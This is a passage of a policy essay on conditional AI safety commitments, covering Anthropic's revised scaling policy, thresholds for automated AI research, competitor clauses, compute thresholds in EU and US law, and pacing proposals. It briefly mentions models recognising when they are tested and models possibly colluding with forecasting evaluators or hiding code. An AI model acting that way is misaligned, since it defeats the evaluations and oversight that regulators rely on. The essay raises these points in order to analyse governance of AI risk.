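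Finally, he expected some rivals close behind Anthropic to treat a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

The third reason depends on a forecast of when Anthropic would cross those thresholds. If its leaders had expected to cross them in 2045, they could have kept the promise and worked steadily towards the safeguards. Signatories of an if-then commitment who expect to reach the threshold soon will be the first to want to change it.

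The second reason is at least as good an argument for having someone else judge the model. If the people who judge it will suffer from an unwelcome answer, a company can either reduce those consequences, as Anthropic did, or choose different judges. Anthropic has also planned for outside reviews, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision in most cases.

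#### The Roadmap as a substitute

Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He gave the analogy of a runner, who will finish faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. The Roadmap is meant to contain such goals, and Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because the company failed to achieve it.

Some early evidence supports this approach. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on October 6, nearly three months early. However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, and it had been moderately confident of success from the start. Meeting such goals can't show that the risk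 is low, since Anthropic chose them partly because they were achievable.

### A promise that its maker can rewrite

In its 2023 proposal, METR had suggested an escape clause to deal with reckless competitors. A developer could continue if it believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing this, such as campaigning for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

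Karnofsky considered having Anthropic keep its promise and use such a clause when needed, but decided against it. To use the clause as METR had worded it, a company would have to declare an immediate catastrophic risk, which it could not honestly do in the grey zone. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn only that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy openly, before the company was forced into a decision.

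Critics replied that a promise means little if its maker can change it this way. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of Anthropic's policy, says that company employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In his view, a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the conditions whenever it likes. He argues that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea at the time, which the policy never listed as a condition.

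Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise. But he points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had specifically said it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He had wanted to get companies to work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

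It matters whether Anthropic changed its mind because of new evidence or because the promise had become too burdensome. Karnofsky says he was surprised by how wide the grey zone was and by how hard to revise people considered the policy. The other problems were already known. METR had discussed reckless rivals in 2023. Karnofsky already believed then that no company could protect its weights from state attackers if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he had assumed that the industry would "figure something out". He also says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. The rewrite was therefore partly a response to evidence and partly a case of time inconsistency.

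That doesn't make the new policy worse than the old one. A company that won't pause alone does less harm by admitting it early than by letting governments and employees rely on a promise to pause. Karnofsky is unsure how regulators will react. They might dismiss the companies' safety recommendations as empty talk, or they might conclude that they can't leave safety up to the companies. He thinks both views are partly right.

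### Would triggers from 2020 have held?

In a thought experiment called "retroactive if-then commitments", people imagine the triggers they would have written a few years ago and then act as though they had committed to them. Someone writing in 2020 might have wanted to halt development if a model could match top virologists at solving laboratory problems, write and run its own software, or noticeably speed up the research of the company that built it. Models can now do all three, and the industry did not halt development when they gained these abilities.

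One explanation is that people get used to each new ability because it arrives soon after the last one and nothing terrible happens in between. The forecasters who thought in 2025 that AI matching the virologists would raise the risk of an epidemic fivefold may have been an example. On this view, we should give more weight to the judgements people made in 2020, when they could consider the question without commercial or competitive pressure.

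People in 2020 also knew much less about AI. They might have assumed that any AI able to write software could do almost everything else, and so halted development over a coding assistant. The experiment suggests asking for a reason whenever someone relaxes a threshold, though it can't show which of today's capabilities we have wrongly learned to accept.

Anthropic has given reasons of this sort for changing a threshold. Its 2023 policy included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help. Reaching it would have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to further tests and faster preparation. It said that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer believed these capabilities,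 at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could reasonably have learned this in a year, but a company that was merely getting used to the danger would probably give a similar explanation.

#### Automated research

In November 2026 Anthropic reached a threshold that it had treated as much more serious. It considers AI research to be automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

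- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- Automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, a year would bring an improvement of 9² = 81 times.

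Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". In August it reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR examined a private version of that report and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a yearly improvement of 9^1.97 ≈ 76 times instead of the 81 times implied by a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

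METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

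Anthropic avoided one mistake of the pandemic bonds by counting what it expects as well as what it observes. Benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof of a faster trend would respond late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than observations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results harder to trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as one limitation of its safety assessment.

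The old policy had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. On Karnofsky's account, crossing it would have required security against state attackers, or a pause if Anthropic couldn't provide that. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than nine months before it announced that it had reached the new threshold. Under the current policy, it plans to do the following:

- carry out ambitious security research
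- keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- publish its findings, subject to outside review

These measures are useful, and a company can carry them out without stopping anything. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy allows it to do this at any time.

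### If rivals don't follow

Other companies' frameworks have the same basic form but differ in how firmly they tie a capability to a response. Karnofsky compared the versions in force in 2024. OpenAI rated its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. It would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was "medium" or below, and would continue developing one only if that rating was "high" or below. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each one needed. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add other protections such as more precise early warning tests.

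OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added clauses about competitors in 2025. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's current clauses are the most detailed. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version in early December. The clauses concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

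| What Anthropic has clear or strong evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
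| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

This reverses the escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal, under which a developer would stop unless it could justify continuing because of its rivals. Under the new clauses, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. The difference matters most when a developer doesn't know how far ahead or how careful its rivals are, because the old wording would then favour stopping and the new wording favours continuing. Developers usually don't know this, because their rivals keep unreleased models secret.

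Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, came to a similar conclusion from the first version of Anthropic's stock market filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he takes the filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's policy allows it to be more cautious than that, and a month later it unilaterally paused new releases.

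Making a safety commitment conditional on competitors' actions is reasonable for any one company, but if several companies do it, their commitments may never take effect. Suppose three developers each promise to add an expensive safeguard once they have strong evidence that the other two have added it. Each is sincere and wants all three to add it. But none has promised to go first, so all three can keep their promises indefinitely without anyone adding the safeguard.

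## Conditional rules in AI law and in current proposals

If three developers are each waiting for the other two to add a safeguard, a law can end the wait by requiring it of all three from the same day. Lawmakers then have to choose what triggers the requirement. Existing laws on the most advanced models mainly use the amount of computing used to train them. Newer proposals use forecasts of disaster, waiting periods or estimates of risk.

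### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

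Such a model would be above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act but below those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, plus yearly revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Same as California |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
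| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, uses compute and revenue thresholds only to decide which companies it covers. Crossing them doesn't by itself oblige a developer to stop training or withhold the model. Each large developer must publish a framework that sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explains what it will do when a model reaches them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law did not stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its promise to pause.

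Compute is a convenient indicator because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. It is also harder to fake than a test result, because training a model to fail a test does not reduce the number of operations already performed. But the amount of compute that a given capability requires keeps falling. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the European threshold. Small models can also learn from the answers of large ones, which gives them abilities that their own training compute would not suggest.

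Abaluck points out two further problems. For most recent models, developers no longer disclose the figures that outsiders need to estimate training compute. Initial training compute also matters less for reasoning models, which do much of their computing when they answer a question.

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold or designate a model below it as a serious risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose one. In California, a state agency must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Compute seems good enough for deciding who must test and report, because testing and reporting cost little compared with training a frontier model, but it would be a poor reason to halt one.

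### Europe's conditional dates

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but these were late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable.

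According to the European Parliament's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission proposed in November 2025 to tie the start of the rules to the standards, with final dates in case the standards never came. The rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission decided that the standards and other compliance tools were available. This trigger depended on companies and regulators being ready, unlike most AI triggers, which depend on a danger appearing.

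The final dates were December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. These dates limited the condition's effect. With a six-month countdown, only a decision before June 2, 2027, would have made the rules for the listed uses start earlier than December.

Parliament's committees rejected the condition by 101 votes to 9 in March 2026, saying it created unacceptable uncertainty (PPC Land, *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*, 2026). In June, Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The law dropped the condition and kept the Commission's two final dates as fixed dates.

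The committees had a fair point, since a company can't easily hire staff and book auditors around a decision that may come in any month. Companies that help write the standards would also have had a reason to finish late. But August 2026 had been a fixed date too, and legislators moved it. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the required standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If the others are still unfinished in late 2027, legislators will have to apply the rules without them or postpone again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time.

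### A withdrawal without a published trigger

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The government had published no threshold for ordering a withdrawal. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give officials early access to their best models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

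Officials with this kind of discretion can react to a danger that no written rule covers, and a developer can't keep its model just below a threshold it doesn't know. But without a published standard, other developers could learn little from the episode about which safeguards would keep their own models available. Outsiders also had no benchmark for judging whether the order was justified or whether 19 days was the right length. By contrast, the Bank of England had published its 7% unemployment threshold, so people could see that it was badly chosen, and the Bank replaced it within six months.

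### Support for workers

Labour-market triggers have a longer history. In the US, the Extended Benefits programme normally adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment insurance in a state when the share of insured workers claiming benefits has averaged at least 5% over 13 weeks and that average is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for job losses from AI. Extra support would start automatically when measures of disruption passed preset thresholds and phase out when conditions improved.

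An outcome indicator is good enough for relief, but the one chosen could still miss many people who have lost income. If companies use AI to avoid hiring graduates, most of those graduates won't qualify for unemployment insurance, so they won't appear in the share of insured workers who claim it. Comparing the claimant rate with earlier years is also a problem in a long slump. If the rate stays at 6% for three years, it is no longer 20% above its past level, and the extra benefits end even though no more people have found work. Congress responded to this problem after the 2008 financial crisis by letting states compare with three earlier years instead of two.

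A trigger that required proof that AI had caused the losses would be worse. Economists might need years to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates and trade, and a worker who has lost a job needs the money whatever the cause. A trigger based on total employment or earnings would avoid the need to establish the cause. It would also pay for some losses unrelated to AI, but that seems a minor drawback for a relief programme.

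### Forecasts as the trigger

Abaluck proposes that governments act before any damage appears. A public agency, or a contractor working for one, would run several AI forecasting systems called evaluators. Each would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. Each evaluator would separately estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. Every question would have to be as fully specified as the GPT-7 example.

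If the forecast risk rose above a threshold, the developer would have to pause work on more advanced models while human auditors investigated. Work would resume only after the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. This is a clearer condition for ending the pause than most triggers have, and the fixed period would prevent the pause from switching on and off when the forecast hovers around the threshold.

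Abaluck leaves the threshold itself for later analysis. He says a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. He also suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the individual risks, which could mislead. If three independent disasters each had a 0.8% chance, the headline would be 0.8%, while the chance of at least one would be

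1 − 0.992³ ≈ 2.4%.

A threshold of 1% would miss this.

The hardest objection to answer is that a regulator would have to act on tiny probabilities, and no forecaster can have a track record on those. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, for example, the threshold for pausing would be about 0.1%. AI systems have also done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

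Abaluck replies that the evaluators should first be tested on more frequent events, such as model release dates, the scores of unreleased models, and security incidents short of disaster. The evaluators would have to beat human forecasters before anyone relied on them. These tests could show whether inside access improves forecasts, but not whether a forecast of 0.1% is right. A sudden rise in the forecast could still be useful, because a forecaster who is wrong about the level of risk may be right that something has recently changed.

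Developers would have strong reasons to hide information, and their models might too. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal liability. He would use evaluators from several sources, without telling developers which ones, to make it harder for models to collude with the evaluators. He accepts that this probably can't entirely prevent a model from hiding code.

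He also concedes that counterfactual forecasts matter more for decisions, since a high conditional forecast shows that some action is needed but not which one. His default response is a pause, the most burdensome option, so the proposal depends heavily on the threshold he has not set. It might work better at first if a low probability triggered a less burdensome response, such as sending in auditors.

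### The theory of speed limits

Abaluck describes conditional forecasts as a way to set speed limits for AI, an idea he takes from *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026). The paper studies a regulator facing a company whose technology may turn out to be good or bad. People learn which it is partly by using the technology more widely, which can't be undone, and partly by waiting.

In an invented example of the problem, a technology can run at a scale of 0, 1 or 3 for two years. For each unit of scale, society gains 1 a year if the technology is good and loses 3 if it is bad. The technology has a 0.8 chance of being good, and a year of use at any scale reveals whether it is. The company receives the same gains as society but bears only a third of the losses. In the second year, scale can rise to 3 but cannot fall.

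| Scale in the first year | Society's expected gain | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Starting at a scale of 1 is best for society because it produces evidence while limiting the damage. Its expected gain is 0.2 in the first year, then 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 in the second. The company would rather start at 3. A regulator can solve this by capping the scale at 1 for a year and raising the cap only if the first year's evidence is favorable.

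Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "adaptive speed limit" for a cap that moves with the evidence. They prove that no other policy does better in the worst case when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Under a further technical assumption, it is also the only time-consistent policy with this guarantee. The regulator has no reason to abandon the cap because it is always set at the level she would choose for the technology given what she knows by then. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, by contrast, required cuts that Congress no longer wanted when they came due.

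A hard cap also protects society when the evidence about the technology is only fairly good. In the example, society loses on average if the chance that the technology is good is below 75%, but the company still gains as long as that chance is above 50%. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which studies a related problem, finds that policies without hard limits can have unboundedly bad results if the company keeps learning just enough to continue while the chance is between 50% and 75%.

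The model's main weakness as a guide to AI policy is that it has only one company, no foreign rival and a regulator who can enforce any cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm. They argue for a type of rule but leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests a limit on recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for AI legislation. In its full form, recursive self-improvement means AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Under the limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

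Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the proposed wait on itself, with an exemption for safety and security work, according to Parekh's commentary on the proposal, *AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

The rule doesn't depend on a forecast of when self-improvement will take off, but it slows development most when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose the wait is 75 days and a company makes no progress on its next model during that time. A model that would otherwise take a year to build would take about a fifth longer, while one that would otherwise take a month would take three and a half times as long. In practice, older models would still help with the work, so the delay would be smaller. Someone who doubts that AI will improve itself rapidly can support the rule because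 they would expect it to cause little delay.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Wait before AI research | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

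These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. In the forecasting model, Anthropic's separate decision to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

#### What counts as much stronger

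Amodei's proposal would cover only models that are much stronger, so the delay depends on what "much stronger" means. The phrase is a good example of Leicht's (2026) complaint in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing AI would mean or how to implement it.

Suppose the law required a wait for any model that improved by at least 50% on a capability index. A company could produce five models, each 10% better than the last. The fifth would be 61% better than the model the company started from (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61), but none would have to wait if the law compared each model with the one before. The law should therefore compare each new model with the best model that has already completed its wait. Regulators would also need an index that developers can't easily manipulate, and a rule for models that keep changing after their main training ends.

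It might be simpler to make every new model wait, as Lifland's calculation assumes. Some trivial updates would then be delayed for no reason, but the company could keep using its older models in the meantime. A needless delay of 14 days would do little harm, but if the wait is 90 days or more, it becomes more useful to define a threshold for which models have to wait.

#### Too short, or too convenient

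Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Amodei replies to such critics that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. The AI Futures Project's figures support Häggström's view that two weeks won't add much safety. The trial's main value is probably practice, since someone has to work out how to separate AI research from other uses before a longer wait can be enforced.

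Other critics suspect that the rules would serve Anthropic through regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who stands to benefit most from the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the need for regulation but objects to letting Amodei set the pace while Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public.

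Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his calls for regulation had brought this accusation before. Parts of the November plan count against it, because they are the opposite of what a company seeking protection would normally ask for. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small competitors. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

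The waiting period could still favour the leader if it applies to any model much stronger than its developer's last one. A company catching up with a large jump would then have to wait too, even though its model does not advance the frontier. If the period instead applies only to a model much stronger than any other company's, the leader waits and its rivals can catch up. Anthropic's own trial applies to models that advance the frontier. A law should use the same test and name a public body to decide which models meet it.

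### The AI Futures Project's pacing plans

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has published a series of proposals for slowing AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options:

| Option | Suggested setting | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | Only a stopgap |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish | Most of the extra time comes before AI is at its most dangerous |
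| Waiting period | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Auditors must recognise when a model is helping with AI research |
| Risk cap | At most about 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors must put a number on the risk |

Publishing the safety research is meant to discourage cheating. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors, so regulators would not have to judge which research was really about safety.

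The risk cap comes closest to regulating what people care about. A company could earn permission to go faster by making its models safer. But the suggested figure is high. It starts from an illustrative 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed, which the group supposes a good regime could reduce to about 40% without losing the US lead over China. With three companies each at 1% a month, the total risk reaches that level after 17 months:

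1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40.

After three years it would be about 66%. A monthly cap therefore limits the total only if someone can forecast how many months the dangerous period will last, and slowing AI down makes that period longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same 75% and 40% figures as inputs to an economic model, so its results can't confirm them.

In August the group thought the risk cap was probably the ideal system, if regulators had time to prepare. By November it was arguing against a similar system, safety-case-based pacing, under which a company must halt development if it cannot convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Amodei's fifth principle is similar, since it would block models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026)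 compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

He also argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and would probably approve dangerous work. This form of regulatory capture differs from the one that worries Amodei's critics, and public control of the agency would not prevent it. Anthropic's years in the grey zone make the concern plausible. A defender of safety cases could reply that a limit on compute would slow safe and dangerous work alike. Westover agrees that a competent body making overall judgements would be best, but doesn't think anyone can legislate for it now.

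#### Conditional and unconditional pacing

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) extends the distinction between conditional and unconditional pauses to slowdowns in general, and argues that nearly all slowdowns need reliable records of how companies use their chips. Without these records, a company could obey a waiting period on the computers that auditors watch and break it on others.

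The group now favours a limit without a capability trigger. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose letting a company use at most 15% of its total compute to make models more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so it would have to move more than three-quarters of that compute to other uses. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI self-improvement by about a year. They don't expect this to be enough, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

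The usual objection is that China would overtake the US. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because it learns so much from American models and methods. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI compute, an advantage that becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. The AI Futures Project would let US companies speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. That exception is itself a trigger, and to apply it US officials would have to measure progress in Chinese laboratories they can't inspect.

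Much of the disagreement is about when to begin. In August the whole group was confident that aggressive pacing should start around the arrival of an Automated Coder, which its members' median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether to start immediately, partly because their forecasts differed. They also worried that by the time everyone agreed an Automated Coder had arrived, AI might already have passed more dangerous milestones. By November, Lifland was calling for companies to begin as soon as possible.
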